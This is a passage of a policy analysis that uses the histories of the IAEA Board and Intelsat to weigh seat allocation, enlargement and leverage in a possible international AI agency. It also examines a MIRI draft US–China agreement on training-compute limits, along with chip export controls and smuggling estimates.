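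The other members had also expected more in return. Bechhoefer and Stein thought the agency could justify the Board's composition only if it soon had substantial nuclear material to distribute. The common pool of material never became important, partly because many members of the US Congress wanted the United States to supply other countries directly and choose the recipients. By the end of 1959 the United States, the agency's own founder, was bypassing it through nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries.

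Legitimacy pressure achieved more after the founding. According to South Africa, most of the drafters had informally agreed to give Africa and the Middle East one of three elected seats that belonged to no region. Morocco, the region's candidate, lost the first election, in 1957. In 1961 the members approved an amendment that added two elected seats and guaranteed three to Africa and the Middle East, but at the same meeting they again failed to elect an African state. Britain then proposed letting two African countries attend the Board without a vote, which some governments called "second-class membership". Ghana and Tunisia accepted this arrangement until the amendment took effect in 1963.

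A larger increase followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The states that would face its inspections met in 1968 and asked for a broader Board. In 1970 the IAEA's members voted by 54 to 9 to enlarge it from 25 seats to 34. The timing suggests that the states facing inspection had gained leverage, because the treaty depended on their signatures. But the reform also suited some advanced states, because it created the additional worldwide seats that West Germany and Italy were to fill.

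### An enlargement waiting since 1999

The Board has not grown as fast as the membership. Egypt made this complaint in 1983, using the figures for the first three dates below. The last row gives the Board's current size and a membership total inferred from the IAEA (2025) report on progress towards the next enlargement.

| Date | Reserved seats | Elected seats | Total | Members of the agency | Share with a seat |
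|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 60 | 38% |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 103 | 33% |
| 2025 | 13 | 22 | 35 | About 180 | 19% |

Elected members have been a majority of the Board since 1973, so the advanced states dominate it less than they did at the start. But members without a reserved seat now face more competition for the elected ones. In 1957 there were 10 elected seats for 47 such members, enough for about 21 per cent of them. In 2025 there were 22 for about 167, enough for 13 per cent.

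In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed five more elected seats for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members but only 15 per cent of the seats. The United States argued that technology and financial support should count alongside geography. Bangladesh replied that this was "a new definition of equitable geographical distribution", and Niger pointed out that the two regions included major uranium producers.

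Many governments sympathised with the five but feared that every other region would then demand more seats. By 1981 the United States and Canada were saying that the Board did not need to grow. The United States later warned that a Board of 44 would find it harder to reach consensus and behave more like a legislature than an executive. Supporters replied that a larger Board would be more transparent and bring in more medium-sized states.

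In 1988 the Board opened two committees, on technical assistance and on administration and the budget, to members without a Board seat, which it could do on its own authority. Enlarging the Board itself requires a two-thirds vote of the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members, so each new member can raise the number of acceptances needed.

The Conference finally approved another enlargement on 1 October 1999. The IAEA reported that 68 of the required 120 states had accepted it by June 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* has since added Niger and Senegal, bringing the total to 70. Four states had accepted in roughly the two years before the IAEA's report. At that rate, the remaining 50 acceptances would take about 25 years.

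Some members could not hold any of the extra seats. A state must belong to a regional group to sit on the Board, and in September 2026 twelve members belonged to none, according to Mayhew.

### Seats by rank in an AI agency

No AI agency has tried this design, so what follows is inference. Its main attraction is that founders could open membership to nearly everyone without giving up their influence. A new capability leader could also get a seat, as India did at the IAEA, without first persuading every founder to like its policies. The regional seats would go to some states far from the frontier, which might make the rules easier for others to accept.

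The agency would need a way to measure which members were most advanced. The IAEA's members never agreed on one. In 1988 a working group compared measures such as population, nuclear power, research, uranium production and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s, experts found fair support for a list of criteria but could not agree how much weight to give each. Governments could have the same argument about chips, research staff and test scores, and companies could train their models to do well on whichever tests decided a seat.

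Annual designation might also be too slow. France was on Lambert's list of important open-weight releases in 2023 but not in 2024. A Board that judged states by such releases could have given France a seat just as its claim was weakening. The United States and China would probably keep their places, so disputes would mostly concern the states below them. Since the outgoing Board makes the designations, its members would be deciding whether their rivals had overtaken them.

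Changing the number of seats would take longer still. The IAEA's quickest enlargement took 16 months from the General Conference's approval to entry into force, whereas open-weight models have been matching the frontier within about three to seven months. China's case suggests a partial solution, because the members let it sit on the Board years before the formal amendment took effect. But they all agreed on that one newcomer, and the same approach would be harder with several claimants whose rank was in dispute.

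An agency could instead tie seats to assets that change more slowly, such as large data centres or chip factories. Rank would then be more stable, but a state might keep its seat after its models had fallen far behind, much as Australia kept one through uranium. The agency could also give a seat to every state above a set threshold. Spain proposed something similar for the IAEA in 1982, with seats for the states that generated the most nuclear power and a Board that grew with the membership. Spain expected the number of designated members to rise from 20 in 1983 to 23 in 1987. With AI, a fixed threshold could admit many more states in far less time, so the agency would have to keep raising it or accept a Board too large to act quickly.

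## A leaders' agency overtaken by rivals: Intelsat

The IAEA's members never agreed how to measure which of them were most advanced. Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites, based each member's votes on the amount of long-distance traffic it sent, which was easier to measure. The United States began with most of the votes and almost all the technology. More than 100 countries eventually joined, but Intelsat still lost its monopoly, partly to American companies.

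### One member with most of the votes

In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of fifteen, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. The United States could have built the system alone, but Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Washington wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, and that imposing a system on other countries would have undermined both aims. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

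The founding agreement, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), listed 19 prospective members: the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and 15 European states. It took effect immediately for eleven countries, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). Each member paid a share of the costs, owned the same share of the satellites and had the same share of the votes. The United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany 6.1 per cent each.

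Any member of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, could join later. But latecomers could together hold no more than 17 per cent, and existing members' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. The US share could therefore fall from 61 per cent to no lower than about 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83).

Important decisions, such as the choice of satellites, needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's own vote. The other 18 members had only 39 per cent, so they could decide nothing important without the United States. The United States needed 12.5 points from them, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so at first at least one European state had to agree. For some decisions about the first satellites, the required margin fell to 8.5 points after 60 days. Those three countries could supply that, so the Europeans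 could delay these decisions but not block them.

Comsat cast the American votes and managed the system. It prepared budgets and chose contractors, though the members' committee had to approve contracts worth more than $500,000. The agreement favoured spreading contracts among members in proportion to their shares, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. American firms, which had a long head start, won most of the early work.

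### The promised renegotiation

The United States obtained these terms quickly by agreeing to reopen them later. The founding agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and a conference within three months of that report. Canada, one of the founders, asked the conference for a "genuinely international" organisation with as many ITU members as possible (*Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements*, 1969). Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, and governments agreed on the text in May 1971. The new agreement took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned. The old rules applied until then, so the delay prolonged American control.

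The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) changed who controlled the organisation much more than who could join it.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of votes | Fixed shares, from forecasts of traffic | Shares recalculated from actual use |
| US vote | 61%, with a floor of about 50.6% | No more than 40% |
| Body for all member states | None | Assembly with one vote per state |
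| Manager | Comsat | Comsat under contract for six years, then Intelsat's own director general |
| Separate international systems | Members committed to a single global system | Members could build them after consulting Intelsat |

The new Board of Governors could pass a proposal with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the weighted votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. A member with 40 per cent of the votes could defeat a proposal under the first rule, but needed three other governors to join it to defeat one under the second. By the mid-1980s, Comsat had only 24 per cent, according to Goodale's *The New Cable-TV Act*. That was still the largest share, but Comsat no longer had the third of the votes needed to defeat a proposal under the first rule.

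Small users also gained a say on the Board, because five or more from the same region could choose a governor together, however little they had invested. The Board had room for only five such groups.

### More users, then more builders

Intelsat had 77 members by the early 1970s. Most of the newcomers wanted to make telephone calls and receive television by satellite but had no prospect of building one themselves. They strengthened the monopoly because each brought traffic and helped pay for satellites that would have cost about the same without that member.

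The ability to build satellites spread more slowly and to fewer countries. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), firms outside the United States received none of the work on the first generation of Intelsat satellites, 3 per cent on the second, 6 per cent on the third and between 28 and 37 per cent on the fourth.

Since votes followed use, a country gained no votes by learning to build satellites. It did gain bargaining power, because it could threaten to use its own satellites and leave Intelsat's idle. According to the CIA memorandum, members accepted regional systems because of pressure from the backers of a Franco-German satellite project, other West European countries and Japan. Dozens of new users had not obtained that concession. If an AI agency followed the same pattern, admitting states that only ran other countries' models would put little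 pressure on its founders, while one new developer could put a great deal of pressure on them. This is an inference, based on likening running AI models to using satellites and building models to building satellites.

### The conditions for launching Symphonie

France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to merge their satellite projects into one, called Symphonie. They planned two satellites over the Atlantic, each able to relay two television channels or several hundred telephone channels. They wanted industrial experience, a larger share of Intelsat's contracts and more political influence. By 1969 France was asking how Washington would react if Symphonie carried telephone traffic between African countries.

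Officially Symphonie was an experiment, but within months its sponsors admitted privately that they saw it as the start of a working system. Intelsat's supporters worried that it would take away Intelsat's customers. Intelsat had to cover its own costs, whereas the two governments could subsidise Symphonie.

Neither country had a rocket that could put the satellites into the right orbit. Since 1965, US policy had been to refuse help that would significantly encourage foreign communications satellite systems outside Intelsat. In October 1968 NASA offered to launch Symphonie for a fee if the two sides could agree that it was experimental. Any later commercial service would have to comply with Intelsat's rules. Symphonie's directors took this as a refusal to launch a working system and chose Europa II, a rocket that European governments were developing together. It could lift only about 400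 pounds to that orbit, so the designers had to give up one of the satellite's three transmitting antennas.

Launches then became part of a larger negotiation. The United States wanted Europe to help pay for the Space Shuttle and other new projects. The Europeans replied that they would need a guarantee that the United States would launch their regional satellites if they gave up their own rocket to do so. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, Rogers called this the most difficult political issue in the talks.

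The United States first offered to launch a regional satellite unless Intelsat found against it. Comsat's president objected, and Johnson (1971), the State Department official in charge of the talks, replied with a stricter condition in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*. The satellite's sponsors would now need the support of two-thirds of Intelsat's Assembly. If all 77 members voted, this raised the number of votes the Europeans needed from 26, enough to block a two-thirds majority against them, to 52. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" of a satellite getting that many if the United States opposed it as harmful to Intelsat.

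Under the permanent agreement, the Assembly's findings on separate systems were only recommendations. US launch policy gave them force, because a European satellite without the Assembly's approval might have no way to reach orbit. Intelsat's monopoly thus depended on one member's control over launches, which the organisation itself did not have.

Europa II failed in flight in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. The Soviet Union could not launch Symphonie before 1976. In June 1974 France and West Germany accepted the American terms, and the satellites went up in December 1974 and August 1975. The contract with NASA limited the satellites to experimental and humanitarian uses, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*.

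### Did the conditions produce Ariane?

On 31 July 1973, ministers from ten European countries approved the rocket that became Ariane. *The genesis of Ariane 1*, a history by ArianeGroup, which now builds the rockets, says the impetus was the US refusal to launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause".

The dates complicate this account. Ministers approved Ariane eleven months before France and West Germany signed the final Symphonie terms, so only the earlier offers and refusals could have influenced the ministers' decision. France had also wanted a European rocket for communications satellites before NASA set any conditions for Symphonie. Time magazine reported its proposal for one during a crisis in the European rocket programme, apparently in 1966.

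Europe also had commercial and political motives. Venditti (2019) argues that European countries needed to pool their resources to compete in an aerospace market dominated by the United States, a need they would have had even if NASA had launched Symphonie unconditionally. CSIS's *What can we learn from Ariane for future space partnerships* calls Ariane a political decision and says that the French president personally made the case for it to the German chancellor.

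France also had to offer its partners something. According to a history published by the European Space Agency (ESA), the package that governments agreed in July 1973 combined Ariane with Spacelab, a laboratory that West Germany wanted to fly on the American shuttle. Britain, which thought it cheaper to rely on American rockets, got a maritime communications satellite. Without these exchanges, France might not have found enough money or partners, however much it resented the American conditions.

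The conditions were probably a contributing cause. They gave French advocates a concrete example of dependence and made it harder for sceptics to argue that Europe could buy launches instead. European governments had by then agreed to prefer their own rockets even if they cost up to 25 per cent more than foreign ones, which suggests that they were willing to pay extra for launches that no other government could withhold. Denying countries AI chips might provoke a similar reaction, though chip factories may be harder to reproduce than rockets.

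Ariane weakened the American hold on launches, but Intelsat became one of its customers. Intelsat first used an Ariane rocket in 1983, and by the time it launched its Galaxy 17 satellite, Ariane had carried more than 60 per cent of the Intelsat satellites in service, according to Arianespace (2020), which sells the launches. By breaking the founder's control of launches, the new supplier therefore threatened the monopoly, but it was also useful to the organisation.

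### Rivals from inside the membership

The permanent agreement let members build their own systems while remaining in Intelsat. For a domestic system, a member had only to consult the Board about technical compatibility. For an international one, it also had to consult the Assembly, which had six months to give its findings, to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The Assembly could expel a state that broke its obligations, but although members had to consult, they did not have to follow the advice they received.

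The agreement did not define "significant economic harm," and members disagreed about what counted as a "region." France wanted regional systems to cover countries linked by history and language, which would have let a European satellite serve French-speaking Africa. The United States opposed a European plan to carry more than television to North Africa and the eastern Mediterranean.

Forethought reports that Intelsat began to compete with domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, chiefly Eutelsat in Europe, Arabsat in the Arab states and Indonesia's Palapa. Intersputnik, which the Soviet Union founded in 1971 as an alternative to Intelsat, remained small. Intelsat's own members therefore did more to end its monopoly than the Soviet Union did.

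American companies next sought to run international systems separate from Intelsat. Orion Satellite applied to the FCC, the US communications regulator, in March 1983, and four more companies, including RCA and PanAmSat, had applied by the end of May 1984. The Reagan administration kept the applications waiting while it decided what to do. In November 1984, Reagan declared in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* (1984) that separate international systems were "required in the national interest" and said that the United States would consult Intelsat about them.

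In 1971 the US government tightened its launch terms to protect Intelsat from European satellites. In 1984 it approved American competitors to Intelsat. Comsat was still Intelsat's largest member, but the government also had to consider companies that wanted to compete with Comsat and customers who wanted lower prices.

Washington tried to protect Intelsat's main business. The FCC reserved ordinary switched telephone and message services for Intelsat and let private systems offer only "customized" services, such as a company's private network. Congress also required the government to meet its duties to Intelsat before authorising a rival, and required at least one foreign authority to approve the rival's use (US Code 2011). Quello (1985), an FCC commissioner, doubted in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello* that these limits would be enough to keep the new systems out of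 the public network.

PanAmSat, an American rival to Intelsat, had its first satellite launched in June 1988 on the first Ariane 4 (Arianespace, 2005). Europe had developed the rocket partly to escape American restrictions that had protected Intelsat.

### Why membership did not preserve the monopoly

Intelsat's members had joined to use its satellites but had not promised to use only those. A state could keep its seat, its votes and its access while its companies built a competitor. If it disliked the Assembly's response, it could leave with three months' notice.

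Enlargement also reduced the founder's stake in the monopoly. Members shared Intelsat's gains and losses roughly in proportion to their investment. As an invented example, suppose a private American system earned $50 million a year and cost Intelsat $100 million. With its original 61 per cent share, the American side would have lost $61 million through Comsat, more than the new company earned. With 24 per cent, it would have lost $24 million, and the country would have gained $26 million overall. Other members would have borne the rest of Intelsat's loss. The calculation leaves out diplomatic costs and benefits to customers, but it suggests why a leader might defend an organisation less firmly as its share declines.

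Intelsat's pricing rule made competition more damaging. Intelsat had to charge every customer the same rate for the same kind of use, which helped countries with little traffic, while rivals could concentrate on the busiest routes. Suppose Intelsat sold 80 circuits on busy routes and 20 on quiet ones at $10 each, earning $1,000, and a rival offered circuits on the busy routes for $6. Matching that price everywhere would cut Intelsat's revenue to $600. Keeping the old price could leave it with only the quiet routes and $200. Charging $6 on the busy routes and $10 on the quiet ones would have earned $680, but the rule didn't allow it. The rule made membership attractive to poorer countries, but it also made it harder for Intelsat to keep richer countries' business.

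Fibre-optic cables added to the competition in the 1990s and took over telephone calls between fixed points. The duty to consult Intelsat applied only to satellites, so it did not protect Intelsat from a different technology that did the same job.

Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Forethought attributes this largely to declining support among developed countries, where competition had made the common system less necessary. The end of the Cold War had also removed much of the United States' reason for using satellites to win influence in poorer countries.

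### A service and a danger

Forethought nevertheless considers Intelsat a promising model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent within five years of its founding and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Its founder also gave up its majority peacefully in a renegotiation. It had promised at the start to renegotiate, but not to give up the majority.

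The example is most useful for an AI agency that would provide something, such as access to advanced models or shared data centres. Like Intelsat, it could admit users cheaply and give them votes based on how much they used. It would probably lose customers once members could get similar models elsewhere, but its members might be no worse off, just as people making telephone calls benefited from the cheaper satellites and cables that hurt Intelsat's monopoly.

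A rival satellite took some of Intelsat's revenue, but a rival AI developer could build the system that an agency restricting a danger existed to prevent. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on Intelsat but proposes that the project have a monopoly on AGI development, in law or in practice. Intelsat's permanent agreement would be a poor basis for such a monopoly, because it allowed members to build separate systems and gave the organisation no power to stop them. The agency would presumably need a binding ban that covered its founders' own companies, and a way to enforce it.

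An AI agency would also have less warning than Intelsat did. Symphonie reached orbit more than seven years after a government agreement, and PanAmSat four years after its application. Intelsat could spend six months studying a proposed rival and still finish well before the launch. Open-weight AI models have been matching the frontier in roughly three to seven months, so an AI agency that spent six months on its advice might give it after the rival model was already public.

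## A draft US–China agreement and the leverage of AI chips

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement that would give its founders, the United States and China, much stronger powers than Intelsat's members had. Intelsat's members could advise against a rival satellite system but could not stop one. Under the draft, the two founders could halt AI training in member states, withhold chips from non-members and, as a last resort, attack a data centre in a country that had never joined. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to this. The draft still matters because it sets out, article by article, how the two founders would treat other states.

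### Counting operations and chips

Training an AI model takes an enormous but countable number of arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues propose limiting that number because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

| Operations used to train a new model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
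| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The draft would also forbid anyone from using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model. The authors had open-weight models in mind. They saw no way to stop people from using copies already in circulation, but thought it feasible to prevent large modifications.

The draft would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). Dozens of models had already passed that limit. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 21 times as many operations, and the authors estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as many. They set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because developers keep getting more out of each operation.

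Officials cannot count operations from outside a building, so they would count chips. The draft uses Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, as its unit. By the draft's figures, one H100 would need about 11,700 days to reach the limit. A cluster of 16 would need two years, 100 would need about four months, and 10,000 would need just over a day. Any cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could check what it was doing. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models.

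The draft would also restrict research. The paper cites evidence that better methods cut the number of operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in three years 16 chips could do the work of 432 today (16 × 3³), and the limit on unmonitored clusters would be much less effective.

### A council of two

The two founders on the Executive Council would decide by consensus, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. The Council could also amend the agreement by itself. Other parties could suggest amendments, attend a review conference every three years and join the Council's debates if invited, but would have no vote. In return, they would pay nothing towards the regular budget, which the Council's members would fund.

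Scher and colleagues liken the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which oversees nuclear inspections. The resemblance is slight, because other states elect most of the Board's members and the Board cannot amend the agency's statute by itself.

The draft has no article on accession and does not specify who may join, who decides on an application or what a newcomer must do first. The authors want as many countries as possible to take part, so they presumably intend ordinary membership to be open, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

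A seat on the Council would be much harder to get. According to the paper, the Council may expand to include states "with significant power or specific leverage over AI development", but the paper sets no test and leaves the choice to negotiation. Changing the governing structure requires an amendment, so a third seat would need the consent of both founders. Each could therefore keep out the other's allies. The new member would also gain a veto over inspections and other matters, so the founders might hesitate to admit even a state they both trusted.

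Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a state party. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, yet it allows IAEA inspections under an agreement with the IAEA and the United States. The authors suggest a similar arrangement for AI, under which Taiwan would be subject to the rules but have no part in making them.

Other members would get chips but would gain little independence. Sales of AI chips between parties would be presumed approved, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consensus. The Council would consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or later leave the agreement. Any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A member could therefore use AI under supervision for decades without learning to make its own chips, which might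 have given it the leverage to gain a seat.

### States that stay out or leave

Parties to the agreement would sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders only in special cases, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. Outsiders could still rent monitored computing power in member states, though the paper suggests that the founders could end this as well.

The draft would let any party take "Protective Actions" if credible evidence showed that an outsider was trying to build superintelligence. The party would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips or use military force. Other parties would promise not to retaliate. The agreement's own Council would review each action afterwards, but it acts only by consensus, so a founder that had ordered an attack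 could apparently block any finding against itself. A founder could likewise block a surprise inspection of its own sites.

A party could leave with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. By comparison, a state could leave Intelsat with three months' notice and keep its satellites. Governments that expected the terms to get worse might be reluctant to join an agreement that was so hard to leave.

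### How much time a pause would gain

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause would gain about six months if the United States paused alone, and a couple of years if China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere. They cite comparisons of different countries' models by Artificial Analysis. Each figure is the time a follower would need to reach the point where the leaders stopped. They say it is unclear how much longer anyone would then need to build superintelligence.

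The six-month figure fits the evidence from open-weight models, which trail the frontier by roughly three to seven months. The longer estimate is harder to check. Followers catch up partly by copying what the leaders publish and sell, and a pause would leave them with nothing new to copy. But followers might hire researchers whom the leaders could no longer employ. In a later reply to critics, MIRI warns that even a few such hires could greatly help an outside project, because few people can advance the frontier.

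A couple of years is very little time to enlarge an international body. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took almost that long to come into force, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group was almost 30 years old before it admitted China. The founders would need to persuade, pay or restrain every serious developer almost immediately, because they could not wait for reluctant states to change their minds.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join once those states understand the danger. They believe that a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could bring in other potential developers or suppress their work. Under MIRI's proposal, the coalition would give new members access to its computing clusters, offer poorer countries technical help, and cover part of their monitoring costs. It would also ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, partly because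 their companies could otherwise undercut law-abiding competitors.

### Who has the chips

The claim is plausible mainly because the founders have so much of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports where the computing power added since 2022 is located and the share that five large US companies own. An earlier Epoch AI estimate compared the performance of different countries' AI computing clusters, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimated what Chinese companies had bought.

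| Measure of AI computing power | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location of capacity added since 2022 (October 2026) | 72% | About 10% |
| Location of cluster performance (May 2025) | About 75% | 15% |
| Ownership (end of 2025) | 71% for five companies | Just over 5% |

Smuggling probably accounts for much of the difference between China's 5 per cent and 10 per cent, since the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that these chips make up about 3 per cent of the world's computing power and a third of China's, which implies that China has about 9 per cent of the world's total.

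On the October 2026 figures, the two founders together have about 82 per cent. All other countries, including US allies, share the remaining 18 per cent. An outsider would therefore start far behind, unless it could buy many more chips.

But some chokepoints are outside the founders' control. Chips from the American company Nvidia provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle.

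The founders would thus need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea from the start, though none of them would have a seat on the Council. These suppliers might well press for a larger Council before any new developer of models did. This is an inference, but four of the IAEA's eight original drafters were uranium suppliers, included for a similar reason.

### Export controls as a test

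The United States has withheld chips from China since 2022, which is a partial test of whether founders could suppress an outsider's AI development. US policy has changed often, and the dates below come mainly from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire, describes the decision to allow the H200, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports the licences that followed.

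| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips |
| October 2023 | It tightens and widens the restrictions |
| December 2024 | It restricts high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules |
| July 2025 | It lifts the restriction on the H20, and China then restricts imports of the chip |
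| December 2025 | It announces that it will allow sales of the much more powerful H200 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | It licenses sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China |
| November 2026 | It announces licences for chip exports to five more countries |

By late 2026, the US had approved sales of AI chips to China, but the licence records are marked "Approved, not shipped". On 18 November, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had ended its sales there.

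US controls had generally allowed Chinese companies to rent American chips in other countries' data centres. The November 2026 rule closes this gap by requiring exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips amid Nvidia scandal* (2026). Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule would take effect after 90 days, which means February 2027. The rule came four years after the first controls, and it restricts buyers in those five countries who were not the target.

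Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. The first started from alleged cases of diversion, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell, giving a median of about 700,000. The results are close enough to support the general scale of the estimate, but both methods depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected.

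Trade statistics also support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

**Chinese production.** A separate Epoch AI report estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. On paper, each Huawei chip has roughly a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip, so the total computing power of Huawei's chips would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

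Memory is the immediate obstacle. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. About 750,000 use a slower kind that Chinese factories can supply, and the other 510,000 use foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

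These figures may exaggerate China's weakness in running models, because running a model often depends more on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from memory, than on arithmetic. If Huawei's best chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a comparable Nvidia chip. Huawei may become a useful supplier to states of chips for running models long before it could equip a state to train a frontier system.

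**The effect on Chinese models.** Chinese companies have made most of the leading open-weight models and stayed within months of the frontier, although the controls have probably slowed them. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei's chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek still relied mostly on Western hardware to serve its users. But a country with far less computing power than the United States can still concentrate enough of it on a few large training runs to stay near the frontier.

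Export controls can keep a rival's total computing power low even when some chips leak through, but a ban on training runs above a set size can fail with much less leakage. On Epoch AI's speculative estimate, Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 500 times the draft's proposed limit. By the draft's arithmetic, about 50,000 H100s could do that in four months, and that is less than a tenth of the estimated number of smuggled chips. A run at the limit would need only 100 H100s for the same period.

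China also retaliated by cutting off shipments of rare earth minerals and magnets. According to SemiAnalysis, the US commerce secretary said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to get those shipments restarted. Chinese regulators later told companies not to buy some of the chips that Washington would allow, so withholding those chips would put little pressure on Beijing. IFP, a US think tank, says the regulators' stated aim was to promote domestic alternatives.

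An agreement between the US and China might work better than export controls because it would put China, the largest buyer of smuggled chips, on the side of the inspectors, and few other outsiders could retaliate as China did. These are strong reasons to expect that the two founders could restrain most states. However, the draft would require much more of them than export controls do, since they would have to stop even fairly small projects everywhere. The frequent changes in US policy also suggest that the founders might trade away the controls for something else they wanted.

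### Why chips give longer leverage than models

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the frontier by roughly three to seven months, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. China cannot get advanced lithography machines, and it probably won't have its own until 2031 or later. The founders could therefore keep their leverage over states that buy chips for years after losing any useful lead in models.

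Part of the reason is that a state has to keep buying chips. It can copy a published model at almost no cost and keep it forever, but chips fail or become too inefficient to be worth running. An outsider that started with 100,000 chips and lost a quarter of its remaining stock each year would have about 42,000 after three years. Its models would still work as well as before, but it could run them for fewer people and would struggle to train better ones.

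This leverage works best on states whose companies and public services need more computing power every year. It works less well on a government that wants one modest cluster for its army, because the cluster might last several years and smugglers could supply replacement chips.

Once an outsider made competitive chips of its own, refusing to sell it chips would achieve little. It could also sell to other outsiders, which would weaken the threat of a cutoff against all of them. The founders would then have a strong reason to co-opt the new supplier, which could reasonably ask for a seat on the Council in return. If the founders waited until its factories were running, they would probably have to offer more.

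China may be approaching that position slowly. Epoch AI calculates that even if Chinese memory production grew 18-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 per cent as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. That would be too little to supply the world, but easily enough to equip a few friendly states.

An outsider could also escape by needing fewer chips. The table applies the threefold yearly improvement to a project that needs 100,000 H100s today. The last column shows how hard Scher and colleagues think it is to find clusters of about that size.

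| Years of progress | H100s needed | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | Easy |
| 2 | 11,000 | Probably easy |
| 4 | 1,200 | Unclear |
| 6 | 140 | Close to the size at which it may become quite difficult |

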